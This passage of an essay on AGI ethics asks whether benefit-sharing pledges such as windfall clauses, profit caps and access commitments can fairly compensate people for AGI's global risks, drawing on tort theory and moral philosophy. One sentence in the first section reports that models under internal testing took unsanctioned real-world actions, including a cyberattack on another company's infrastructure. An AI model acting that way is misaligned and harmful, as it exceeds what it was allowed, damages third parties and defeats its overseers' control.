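# Benefit-sharing pledges as compensation for the global risks of AGI development

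## Who bears the risks of building AGI, and what have they been promised?

A benefit-sharing pledge is a promise to share part of the gains from artificial intelligence (AI), as money, ownership or access, beyond what people get as ordinary customers. Some leading AI companies and some of their owners have made such pledges, and scholars have designed others. The pledges carry moral weight because a handful of firms are trying to build artificial general intelligence, an attempt they themselves call dangerous. The danger reaches people in every country, nearly all of whom had no say in it. One reply is that everyone will get a share of the gains. Whether such a share could turn a one-sided risk into a fair exchange is a question of ethics, arithmetic, contract law and trust.

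### AGI and its dangers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Researchers and companies have not agreed on anything more exact, and their definitions measure different things. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in economic terms in its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines it by cognitive ability, as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores AI on ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and the storing of new long-term memories. According to the paper, the score does not directly predict how much work AI will take over. OpenAI's definition is more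 useful for assessing a promised share of the gains, because a system that outperforms people at most paid work could bring its owners much of the income that people now earn by doing it.

The dangers are global, and the most extreme outcome is human extinction. Misuse occurs when a person or group uses an AI system to do harm, for example to make a biological weapon or to attack the computers that run hospitals and power grids. Loss of control occurs when AI systems act in ways that nobody intended and the people in charge cannot stop them. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, names biological weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control as catastrophic risks that the most advanced developers should have to test for. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats sudden and gradual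 loss of control as separate risks, and adds environmental and geopolitical ones.

Before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The full sentence, quoted in DMNews's *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (Brown, 2026), is more guarded than the headline because it describes concerns, shared by some people inside the company, about what such systems could do without appropriate safeguards. Anthropic also told investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

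These disclosures may partly reflect legal caution, since securities law obliges a company to disclose what might hurt its investors and lawyers tend to list everything. But no securities rule required Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, the range that Nolan cites. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, cited by Fortune (2026), the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced systems. The survey is old for this field, and these numbers are guesses. Smaller failures of control have already happened. Fortune also reports that models under internal testing at Anthropic and OpenAI took unsanctioned actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the infrastructure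 of Hugging Face, another AI company.

### Nonreciprocal risk

People often endanger one another by driving, keeping dogs or lighting fires, and mostly they owe each other nothing for it. What would make the danger from AGI different?

A well-known answer comes from the theory of tort law, which governs when one person must pay for another's injury. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, Fletcher (1972) sought to explain why courts sometimes make people pay for accidents even when they took reasonable care. He proposed that victims have a right to compensation when their injury comes from a risk "greater in degree and different in order" from any risk they imposed on the person who hurt them. Such a risk is nonreciprocal, meaning that the people exposed to it impose no comparable danger in return.

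Fletcher's own example is a pilot flying over a row of houses, who endangers the people below while they do nothing to endanger the aircraft. If it comes down on a house, the pilot or the aircraft's owner must pay for the damage, however carefully the pilot flew. Two aircraft in the same airspace endanger each other to about the same degree, so after a mid-air collision one side can recover damages only by showing that the other was negligent.

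Fletcher set this view against a rival that he called the paradigm of reasonableness, on which a court weighs the risky activity's costs and benefits to society. If the benefits are larger, victims bear their own losses. So if AGI would cure diseases and end poverty, and these gains outweighed the danger, the companies would owe their victims nothing on the reasonableness view. On Fletcher's view, the social value of the activity doesn't affect liability, and someone can be right to take a risk and still owe compensation for the harm. He discusses a Minnesota case from 1910, *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, in which a captain kept his ship tied to another man's dock through a two-day storm, and the ship did five hundred dollars' worth of damage to the dock. The court agreed that putting out to sea would have been foolish and that the captain had acted reasonably, but it still held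 the shipping company liable for the damage.

AGI development is a lot like the flight over the houses. A shopkeeper in Lima does nothing that endangers an AI company in San Francisco. The company's staff would die in a global catastrophe along with everyone else, just as pilots die in crashes, but Fletcher's test concerns the risks that victims impose on the risk-taker, and the shopkeeper did not impose this one. Rival AI companies are more like the two aircraft, since each exposes the other to roughly the same risk. Fletcher does allow for excuses, such as that the person could not have known of the danger, but a company that has disclosed the danger in its prospectus would struggle to use that excuse.

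Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral rationale for nonreciprocity and argues that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and how the benefits of the risky activity are distributed. The first hardly helps AI developers, since they can stop building, while people elsewhere cannot move out of range. The second might help them. On Fletcher's view, sharing the gains from a risky activity would not by itself change who owes damages, but on Slavny's it might. Slavny is writing about liability for injuries, not corporate promises, but a view like his gives a benefit-sharing pledge some moral significance.

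### Owners and risk bearers

A risk bearer is anyone exposed to the dangers of AGI development, whether or not they use or profit from AI. If those dangers include extinction, everyone is a risk bearer, though far fewer people own the companies developing AGI.

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, this left its nonprofit arm, the OpenAI Foundation, with 26% of the operating company, Microsoft with roughly 27%, and current and former employees and investors with the remaining 47%. The operating company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The Foundation appoints those directors and can replace them.

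Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too. When its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of it and Google 13.4%, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The two companies had invested roughly $51 billion, and their stakes were worth about $308 billion at the offer price. Their shares carry no votes. Anthropic's seven co-founders keep control through a single share of a special class.

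These figures slightly understate how widely ownership is spread. A saver whose pension fund holds Microsoft or Amazon owns a small part of AGI development without having chosen to, and since November anyone with a brokerage account has been able to buy Anthropic shares directly. But a person with no savings owns nothing and faces the same risk from an engineered pathogen. Brown notes that the buyers at least got a warning, because the law requires one, and that nobody asked everyone else for their consent. Buying shares gave the buyers part of the upside but did not change their exposure to the danger.

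### Ordinary benefits, pledged transfers and damages

Talk of "sharing the benefits of AI" tends to run together things that have little to do with one another.

The ordinary benefits of using AI include tutoring for a few dollars a month, faster reading of hospital scans, and drugs that AI systems helped to find. These benefits may be enormous, and some will reach people who never use a chatbot. But they come through normal trade, in which the company gets paid, and customers also expect benefits from products that endanger nobody.

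A pledged transfer is something extra that a company or government gives away because it promised to. Damages go to particular people whom AI has already harmed, and who usually have to sue to get them.

Companies often leave unclear which of these they are offering. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and in *Built for broad benefit* it speaks of "distributing the benefits of this technology as widely as possible". It could go a long way towards that by selling cheap subscriptions in every country, without transferring anything to anyone. OpenAI was more exact in its 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond*, where it treats the fair distribution of benefits and the fair sharing of access as separate questions, but it proposes both as topics for a global conversation and commits itself to no particular answer.

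Compensation for risk can also differ in timing. Ex ante compensation is a benefit given for exposure to a risk, whether or not harm follows, such as a yearly cheque from an airport to every household under its flight path. Ex post compensation is paid after harm has occurred, as when an airline pays for a roof its aircraft has destroyed.

Fletcher's theory is about payment after harm occurs, which would be enough for many harms from AI. If an AI system helps to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital can sue someone. Compensation becomes harder to get as the harms get larger. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophic incident might cause losses that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover. After an extinction, there would be no claimant, court or company left. Damages are therefore least available for the harms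 that set AGI apart from other risky products, and anyone who thinks risk bearers are owed something for those harms has to look for a way to provide it beforehand.

Benefit-sharing pledges are an attempt to compensate people for the risks of AGI development, but their timing is odd. An airport that compensates its neighbors pays while the planes are flying, whereas most pledges would pay only once AI has made somebody extremely rich, after the world has come through at least part of the danger. Until then, the people bearing the risk have only a promise, which will pay nothing to those killed by a catastrophe or to anyone else if the catastrophe comes first.

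### The kinds of pledge

The promises and proposals come in six main forms.

- A windfall clause is a commitment that an AI company makes in advance to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large. It costs the company very little unless that happens.
- A profit cap is a limit on what investors can earn, with anything above it going to a nonprofit. OpenAI had one from 2019 until the restructuring of 2025.
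- A share pledge commits ownership instead of profits: a company, its founders or its staff promise shares, or the money from selling them, to charity or some public purpose. Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away most of their wealth, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reported, and the company has a public benefit fund, which Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, mentions.
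- A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone in a population, without conditions. In the versions that concern AI, the money would come from AI companies or from taxes on them.
- A public wealth fund is a publicly owned investment fund whose returns can go to citizens, either as payments or as public spending. If the fund owns part of the AI companies, citizens gain when the companies do.
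- An access commitment is a promise to give countries or groups the use of AI systems, computing power or know-how. It need not involve any cash, and it matters most to countries that have no advanced AI industry of their own.

Most of these pledges rest on the idea, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom has defended as a matter of fairness, that people who share the risk should share the gains. A pledge could fall short of this in two ways. A company might pay everything it promised and still not give enough to people who never agreed to a danger that might have killed them. Or it might not pay. At the end of 2025 the OpenAI Foundation held shares and share rights worth about $167 billion, and it made about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It therefore gave roughly one dollar for every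 four thousand it held. This doesn't prove bad faith, because the Foundation had held its new stake for only two months by then and a charity can have good reasons to spend slowly. But it does show how large the gap can be between the wealth held for humanity and the wealth handed over.

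## Why might a share of the gains make the risk fair?

Bostrom made the fairness argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which is about AI that far surpasses people at almost all intellectual work. He thinks such AI could follow soon after AGI. He argued that whoever builds it endangers everyone on the planet, including people who do not consent, so fairness requires at least that everyone also gets a share of the upside. He proposed a matching rule, the common good principle, under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals.

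In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) propose a requirement they call universal benefit, under which everyone who is alive when superintelligence arrives, or whom its arrival could harm, should receive part of the gains. This would compensate them for a "risk externality", a danger that one party creates and others bear. The paper's example is a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She shares the risk, so she should also get "some commensurate portion of the benefits if things turn out well".

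The final requirement omits the important word "commensurate", so any share of the gains would satisfy it. If the girl has faced a one-in-ten chance of death, a dollar would meet the requirement without being commensurate with that risk.

Bostrom and colleagues think the point holds well beyond AI. Under their Risk Compensation Principle, policymakers should consider arranging compensation for people whom someone else's activity puts at risk, especially where compensation after the harm would be impossible because the victim is dead or whoever is responsible can't pay. But they caution that if innovators must pay for every danger they create and earn nothing from the benefits that spill over to others, they will give up on some experiments that are worth doing. An AI company could fairly cite this, since it deserves some credit for cures that reach people who never pay it.

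Sharing might also cost the winner little. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a world economy 50 to 75 times its present size, which takes about six doublings. Five percent of its output would pay every person alive $40,000 a year. In a separate, more extreme example, a single state is so rich that a tenth of a percent of its income would give everyone on Earth an excellent life. In that case, it matters most that the state gives something. People also have a selfish reason to agree on sharing early. While nobody knows who will build superintelligence, it makes sense to pool some of the winnings in advance, because most people would rather have a decent income for certain than a tiny chance of a vast one. That reason has weakened since 2018, because a handful of companies are now well ahead and a likely winner has less need for insurance.

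Even if people who impose the risk owe others a share of the gains, it doesn't follow that sharing makes it acceptable to impose the risk. A driver who knocks someone down ought to call an ambulance, but calling one doesn't make the driving acceptable. Showing that sharing makes the risk fair requires a theory of when one person may put another in danger.

### When may one person endanger another?

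*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) explains why two simple theories fail. One holds that your right that I not kill you includes a right that I not create any chance of killing you. That would forbid me from driving through your town. The obvious fix is to ignore chances below some cut-off, but nobody has found a principled place to put it.

The other theory adds up everyone's expected gains and losses, regardless of who carries the risk. Hansson describes a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who will have a 90% chance of dying, or vent the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbors a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. Venting means ten expected deaths and sending the repairman means 0.9, so the sum favors sending him. Hansson thinks a rational manager may still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to him.

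His own answer lies in between. Everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that right can be overridden when the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's own advantage. Driving roughly meets this condition, because drivers endanger one another and all get to travel. AGI development involves no such exchange of risks, since a shopkeeper in Lima endangers nobody in San Francisco. A share of the gains could supply the missing advantage. It is less clear that it could make the system equitable, because a few companies would still choose how much danger to create for everyone else.

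In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick considers three ways a society could treat a risky activity. It could ban the activity, allow it if those who are actually hurt are compensated, or allow it if everyone exposed to the risk is paid, whether or not they are hurt. Extinction rules out the second option because no one would survive to be compensated. That leaves a ban or compensation in advance, which a benefit-sharing pledge roughly attempts to provide.

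Nozick also thought that full compensation, which he defines as leaving a person no worse off than before, divides the gains unfairly. Suppose that exposing you to some risk is worth $1,000 to me, and that $100 would make up for it. If I had to ask you first, you might hold out for $400. If I can go ahead without asking and pay only full compensation, you get $100 and I keep the other $900. This unfairness is one of his reasons for not letting people do whatever they like to others so long as they pay. Another is that people dread some harms even when they know they would be compensated, and a scheme that pays only the victims gives nothing to those who were afraid but unharmed.

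The theory most favorable to the exchange comes from the philosopher Johann Frick. He is a contractualist, which means roughly that he thinks an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject every principle that would permit it. Contractualists weigh each person's complaint separately, so no number of headaches can outweigh one death. Aaron James explains in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) why they have trouble with risk. Most public policy becomes hard to justify if people may complain about how things actually turned out, because almost any policy leaves somebody badly off. But if they may complain only about their prospects beforehand, contractualism starts to look like ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

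Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) defends ex ante contractualism, the view that we should judge a policy by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. Suppose a disease would kill one child in a hundred, and a vaccine against it would kill one in a hundred thousand. Some children will die of the vaccine, but nobody can tell in advance which ones. Every child's prospects are better with the vaccine, so on this view no child has a complaint against the program.

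The same reasoning applies to AGI. If AGI and a pledge together give every person better prospects than they would have without them, nobody can reasonably object. The risk doesn't need to be mutual, and the company's motives don't matter.

Korbinian Rüger argues in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that ex ante contractualism has consequences contractualists would find very hard to accept, and that they should look at outcomes instead. To apply this to AGI, suppose that launching it carried a 10% chance of killing everyone. Now suppose instead that it was certain to kill a tenth of humanity, with no way to tell in advance who would die. Each person's own chance of dying is the same in both cases. Most people would be appalled at a company that knowingly killed 800 million people so that the rest could live better, and it is hard to see why gambling with everyone's lives should trouble them less.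 If anything, the gamble is worse, since it could leave nobody to carry on.

### Gains that could compensate and gains that do

Hansson and Frick both ask how each person fares. Much public policy relies on a weaker test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the winners gain enough that they could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually compensate anyone.

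Suppose a factory brings its owners and customers $10 million a year and does $2 million of damage to the neighbors' health. It passes a standard risk-benefit analysis whether or not the neighbors are compensated, because the total benefit exceeds the total harm. Everybody is better off if the owners pay the neighbors $3 million, but the neighbors lose $2 million if they are paid nothing. Hansson describes a similar case, a polluting plant in Sweden whose economic benefits to the country outweigh the total health risk. The people next door bear all of that risk and get a much smaller share of the benefits. Standard risk-benefit analysis ignores this unequal distribution, and Hansson thinks ordinary moral intuition would find that implausible.

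A decent defense of the test is that gains and losses roughly even out over a lifetime. Governments approve thousands of projects, and someone who loses from a new road may gain from a new hospital, so nobody has to calculate and deliver thousands of small payments. But this works only for losses that people survive. Hansson makes a related point that averages are a good guide to traffic deaths, which are numerous, but not to something like a nuclear war, which no run of other decisions could balance out. The same is true of extinction, because the dead can't gain from later projects.

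AGI might easily pass the Kaldor-Hicks test, which requires only that the winners gain enough to be able to compensate the losers. A chief executive's claim that AGI will cure diseases and create enormous wealth could establish, at most, that it passes this test. A pledge adds a promise that the winners will actually compensate everyone else. Pledges matter morally only because of that promise, so a pledge that its maker can drop at will adds very little.

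The factory's owners can use its profits to pay neighbors who fall ill. If AGI caused human extinction, there would be no gains to share and no one to receive them, so a pledge can't compensate for the worst loss. It can only improve the futures in which people survive, which improves their overall prospects under a risk they had no choice about taking.

### Might AGI be worth the risk without any transfer?

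If AGI would improve everyone's prospects by itself, perhaps the companies owe nothing extra. Ex ante contractualism, which judges a risk by each person's prospects beforehand, suggests this. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the theory often cannot explain why even the victims of a risky practice should be compensated, since if their prospects were good beforehand, they were merely unlucky.

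In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) offers numbers that would support the claim that a share of the gains makes the risk fair. He compares developing superintelligence to risky heart surgery, rejecting the common comparison with Russian roulette. The patient may die in surgery but will die soon without it. Everyone alive is in a slower version of this position, and about 170,000 people die every day.

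His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. If the launch goes well, he assumes, medicine will hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

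which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33%. The figure also assumes that a year in the distant future is worth as much as next year. With a discount of 3% a year, the middle rate in Bostrom's later models, the 1,400-year case breaks even at about 44%. These risks are still several times higher than most people would tolerate from anything else, and at the break-even point, launching leaves people no better off on average than never launching. Bostrom nonetheless labels such thresholds "acceptable" risk in his tables and concludes that even high chances of catastrophe are often worth accepting. He also says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

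He also considers waiting, which gives researchers time to make AI safer but means that people keep dying of other causes in the meantime. If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, then on his basic formula, without discounting, it is best to launch when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to about 19%. Starting from 50%, that takes a little over nine years. In his more elaborate models, it is often best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, while researchers study the real system.

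People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain, so Bostrom argues that they should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. If he is right, some of the people with the least say over AGI have the most to gain from it, which considerably strengthens the case for the exchange.

Longer lives can compensate people for the risk of AGI only if they get the medicine. Bostrom's model gives everyone the 1,400 years, and his paper doesn't address who profits from AGI. Someone who will never get the treatments has 40 years left with or without AGI, so any added risk of death makes them worse off. In the model, a one-in-ten chance of getting the treatments raises the break-even risk to about 77%, so even a little access can justify a large risk. Prices may fall until almost everyone can afford the treatments, as happened with mobile phones. But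 the argument that nobody needs a transfer depends on people getting the treatments, which is what an access commitment would promise.

Some readers doubt that a share of the gains would make the risk fair. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter feared that powerful people would align AI to themselves and dominate everyone else forever, which could be worse than death. Another replied that there is no economic reason to keep servants once machines do everything better, and that rich people who are merely selfish will help others if it costs them almost nothing. This may be true, but everyone else would then be relying on the generosity of whoever controls the AI.

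Other critics object to what the model leaves out. In the same discussion, the researcher Jan Kulveit complained that the surgery comparison ignores the patient's wishes, because a planner decides whether and when to operate. The mathematician Olle Häggström makes a similar complaint in *Full speed ahead!* He guesses that the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also objects that the paper does not consider future generations or consent.

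Bostrom replied on LessWrong that he was exploring one moral perspective among several and wouldn't endorse it as the whole truth. Considering only people alive today is a reasonable starting point for deciding what risk bearers are owed, since they are the ones who face the danger and could receive a payment. But many of them also want their grandchildren to live and humanity to continue. Extinction would take that from them too, so any account of what they are risking has to include it.

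The choice of alternative also matters, and AGI looks very good when the alternative is never building it. Bostrom agreed in the discussion that progress in longevity medicine by other means would, for people alive today, favor a later launch. A drunk surgeon can't defend operating by saying the patient would have died without surgery if a sober surgeon would have been available in time. Similarly, if a slower and safer route to AGI would bring most of the same benefits, those benefits don't compensate for the extra risk of rushing.

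### Four conditions for a fair exchange

These arguments don't agree on everything, but between them they suggest four conditions that a fair exchange would have to meet.

1. The benefit reaches each person exposed. A large total is no help to the neighbor who gets the smoke and none of the profits, and a high average life expectancy is no help to someone who can't get the treatment.

2. It outweighs the risk for that person. The comparison should be with the best safer course available, and the answer will differ between a healthy 20-year-old and a dying 80-year-old. How much money it would take is a matter for arithmetic, but "some share" is clearly not always enough.

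3. It is assured. Risk bearers live with the danger first and collect later, if at all. If a benefit has only an even chance of arriving, it is worth about half as much to them beforehand.

4. It comes on terms the person could accept. A payment that leaves people barely no worse off, while the company keeps everything else, is one that many would have refused if anyone had asked.

The word "could" is there because asking everyone may be unworkable. Häggström (2025) points out in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that giving each person a veto would amount to banning any project that affects many people, though he thinks AI companies still need democratic consent. But imagined agreement also has a weakness. Hansson notes that reasonable people follow different rules when they face risk, and nobody has shown that they would all agree to the same dangers. Some would accept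 a small chance of extinction in return for a much longer life, while others would refuse whatever the reward, and their refusal isn't obviously unreasonable.

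## Can payment stand in for consent?

People might benefit from an exchange they would have refused. Suppose a shopkeeper in Lima would not have accepted a risk of extinction for any sum of money. Nobody asks him, AGI arrives safely, and he receives a generous cheque every year. He is richer and may well be glad. Does he still have a complaint?

### A gift that nobody requested

In 1999 the legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin described a similar case. A man called Wealthy wants to give part of his fortune to the people of a neighboring island, who are already comfortable. He has no way of talking to them, so he drops blocks of gold from the air, trying not to hit anyone. Most of the islanders are delighted. But one block breaks the arm of a man called Unlucky, who keeps the gold and would have got nothing if it had missed him. Shiffrin thinks Unlucky can still claim damages for the arm, even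 if he is better off overall.

If a rescuer breaks a drowning woman's arm while pulling her out of the water, hardly anyone thinks he owes her money, even though he has injured her while making her better off overall. Teaching notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’* give Shiffrin's explanation that it is generally permissible to harm someone to save them from a larger harm, but not generally permissible to cause the same harm to give them a pure benefit, meaning one that doesn't consist in preventing harm. You may burn a man's arm without his consent to keep his face from burning, but it is much less clear that you may do so to make him very handsome.

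AGI could bring benefits of both sorts. A cure for someone with a fatal disease is a rescue, while an extra $10,000 a year for a dentist in Zurich is gold from the sky. The same $10,000 would be closer to a rescue for a family that can't afford food. Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to heart surgery gets much of its force from treating everybody as a patient who needs rescuing. That fits an 80-year-old with heart failure. A healthy 20-year-old also needs rescuing from old age, but not for decades, so she could wait for a safer surgeon. On Shiffrin's view, then, a pledge of medicine, or of money for very poor people, could justify more risk than a pledge of equal payments to everyone.

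One of several objections in the MIT notes is that falling gold could kill someone. Wealthy would deserve blame for that risk even if every block missed, and without it, it is less obvious that he did anything wrong. This may well weaken Shiffrin's general theory of harm and benefit, but it doesn't help an AI company, because the danger of death is what people object to.

Another objection is that consent explains the difference between the two cases better than any contrast between harms and benefits. A drowning woman would surely agree to a broken arm, whereas Unlucky might have refused the gold. Shiffrin answers that the difference remains even when both people are equally likely to agree. She adds that people vary more in which benefits they want than in which harms they want to avoid, so it is harder to guess whether they would consent to a benefit. Neither view helps an AI company much,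 because a pure benefit can't justify the risk if Shiffrin is right, and the company has to guess what eight billion people would have said if her critics are.

The most serious problem for Shiffrin's argument is that it gives almost every child some claim against its parents, a conclusion she accepts. She was writing about whether children could sue over having been born with a painful condition, but her reasoning extends to ordinary births. Life is usually a benefit, yet it comes with illness, grief and death, and no child agreed to any of that. Many people will think an argument with this conclusion must be mistaken. Perhaps it is, but parents have an excuse that AI companies lack, because a child can't be consulted before it exists, while nearly everyone whom AGI endangers today is old enough to be consulted.

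Unlucky can also keep the gold and sue over the injury to the arm. Likewise, someone who had received an AI dividend for ten years could still sue if an AI system injured her. A company that offered a pledge in place of its ordinary liability would be asking people to pay for their own injuries with the money it gave them.

### Rights that can be taken for a price

The law doesn't always require consent. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes three ways the law can protect a right.

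- Under a property rule, anyone who wants the right must buy it from its holder, at a price the holder accepts.
- Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy the right without asking, provided they pay a price that a court or another public body has set.
- Under a rule of inalienability, the holder may not sell the right at all.

The same house can be protected by a property rule, a liability rule, and an inalienability rule in different situations. Under the property rule, a neighbor who wants the house has to make an offer the owner accepts. Under the liability rule, the government can take it for a public purpose if it pays the officially assessed value. Under the inalienability rule, the owner can't validly sell it to anybody while drunk.

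The law sometimes lets people take things without asking because negotiations can fail even when a sale would benefit everyone. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a town whose 100,000 citizens would each pay $100 for a park, or $10 million in total. The land belongs to 1,000 owners who each value their plot at $8,000, or $8 million in total, so there is a price at which everyone gains. But each owner has a reason to hold out for more, and if enough of them do, the total passes $10 million and the town doesn't get its park. A liability rule solves this by letting the town take the land at an official price. Accidents call for a liability rule for a similar reason, since nobody could drive if drivers had to buy permission from everyone they might hit.

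Paying afterwards doesn't always excuse taking something without consent. A thief who gets caught can't settle the matter by paying for what he stole. Calabresi and Melamed point out that if he could, anyone could be forced to sell their property at an official price, which might be well below what it was worth to them. They think this applies even more strongly to people's bodies. They also explain why the law treats the thief more harshly than the careless driver. The thief knows what he is going to take and from whom, so he could have asked first, whereas the driver doesn't know whom he will hit, if anyone.

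A company building AGI resembles both. Like the driver, it doesn't mean to hurt anybody and can't negotiate with everyone it endangers. But unlike the driver, it knows whom it is endangering, because the danger extends to everyone. Calabresi and Melamed's closest example is a factory that pollutes the air of 10,000 neighbors. They would normally choose a liability rule there, because bargaining with so many people is impractical and a court often can't tell who could avoid the damage at the lowest cost. Where a court can tell, they see no efficiency reason to allow a deliberate taking. AI companies can avoid the danger more easily than a shopkeeper in Lima can. Whether they can do so at low cost depends on how much the world would lose if they stopped, which is one of the most disputed questions in the debate.

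Even if a liability rule is the right one, a benefit-sharing pledge falls short of it. A liability rule makes the taker pay a price set by a public body, whereas a company that makes a voluntary pledge decides for itself what the danger it creates is worth, and it may have left itself ways not to pay. In the example, this would be like the town seizing the land and giving the owners whatever the mayor thought was generous. If a legislature set the size of the share and courts could collect it, the arrangement would look much more like a lawful taking.

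There is a good case for going further with extinction and making the right inalienable, so that no one can sell it. One of Calabresi and Melamed's reasons for forbidding a sale is that it would hurt third parties. A landowner who sells to a polluter harms the neighbors, and if there are too many neighbors for any buyer to afford to compensate, it is cheaper to forbid the sale. They also cite the fear that pollution will leave future generations with dangers they can't reverse. Extinction is an extreme case of both problems. Anyone who sold permission to risk it would be selling their neighbors' lives along with their own. If a company offered everyone on Earth a payment and nine people in ten took it, those who refused would be in as much danger as the rest.

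### Losses that money can't replace

Even an honest public body might struggle to set a price, because some losses have no equivalent in money. The political philosopher Robert Goodin makes this argument in *Theories of Compensation* (1989). He does not claim that such losses are infinitely bad, and he points out that hardly anyone treats anything as infinitely valuable in practice.

Goodin distinguishes two kinds of compensation. Means-replacing compensation gives people another way to pursue the same ends, such as an artificial leg for someone who has lost a leg. Ends-displacing compensation gives them some other satisfaction of equal value, such as a Mediterranean cruise for someone who has been bereaved. Economists often see no important difference, because both leave people as well off as before by their own standards. Goodin thinks the difference is crucial when a government takes something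 by force, because means-replacing compensation lets people carry on with the life they chose, while ends-displacing compensation means somebody else has decided that they should have a different life of about the same value.

Goodin compares this to someone selling his house without his knowledge. The seller gets an excellent price, hands over all the money, and explains that Goodin would certainly have agreed if he could have been reached. Perhaps he would have, but he didn't, and Goodin thinks that is enough to violate his autonomy.

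Goodin finds some support in how governments treat people who are ill or injured. A British survey from the late 1970s covered eighteen kinds of financial aid for them, and only four or five paid anything for pain or lost abilities. The rest replaced lost income or covered extra costs. I wouldn't put much weight on this, since governments also have a simpler reason not to pay for pain. Such payments are expensive, and pain is hard to measure.

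The distinction matters most for things with no close substitute. Goodin borrows an example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser. A woman would pay $5,000 for treatment that cuts her risk of breast cancer from 10% to 5%, which implies that a healthy breast is worth $100,000 to her. Another $5,000 would buy her $100,000 of insurance, but she may sensibly refuse because the money wouldn't give her the breast back. Goodin concludes that it is better to prevent the loss of something irreplaceable than to compensate for it. By the same reasoning, a company with a billion dollars to spend on the people who bear its risks might do more for them by spending it on safety than by sending it to them.

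Death is the clearest example of a loss that money can't compensate. Nobody would be left to collect damages after an extinction, so the threat of damages can't deter it either. Courts award damages partly to make dangerous conduct expensive, and Goodin cites the principle that "it should not be cheaper to kill than to maim". Yet a company might owe millions if its AI crippled a hospital and nothing if its AI killed everyone. The prospect of dying too ought to deter the company's staff more than any lawsuit, but it hasn't stopped executives who openly say the danger is real.

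Goodin argues that paying for the destruction of something irreplaceable can't be what makes it right, not that such destruction is always wrong. Someone could accept this and still think that curing fatal diseases justifies the risk of AGI. Goodin also doesn't object to voluntary trades. Roofers and miners take extra danger for extra pay, and most people see nothing wrong with that as long as the workers had a real choice.

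A better defense of pledges is that they needn't consist of money. Medicine that slows aging, for example, would give people more years of life in return for a risk to their lives. That is much closer to compensating someone for a lost leg with an artificial leg than with a cruise. The pledge would still do nothing for anyone who dies before the medicine exists, but it at least offers people, in advance, more of what they stand to lose.

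Writers on climate change have applied Goodin's distinction to people who lose their homes to rising seas. *The Irreplaceability of Place* argues that neither kind of compensation works for the loss of a homeland, and that offering another good in its place can add to the harm. *Loss and Damage from Climate Change* agrees that money doesn't legitimize a policy that costs lives or sacred places, but says this is no reason to withhold payment, since communities that have suffered such losses often seek justice through money. This seems right for AGI too, since people can take a share of the gains without agreeing that it made the risk acceptable.

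### Nobody can ask everyone

AI developers can reply that no one could get consent from everyone affected. Häggström noted that a veto for every person would block any project that affects many people, and the park example shows how serious this problem is with just 1,000 landowners.

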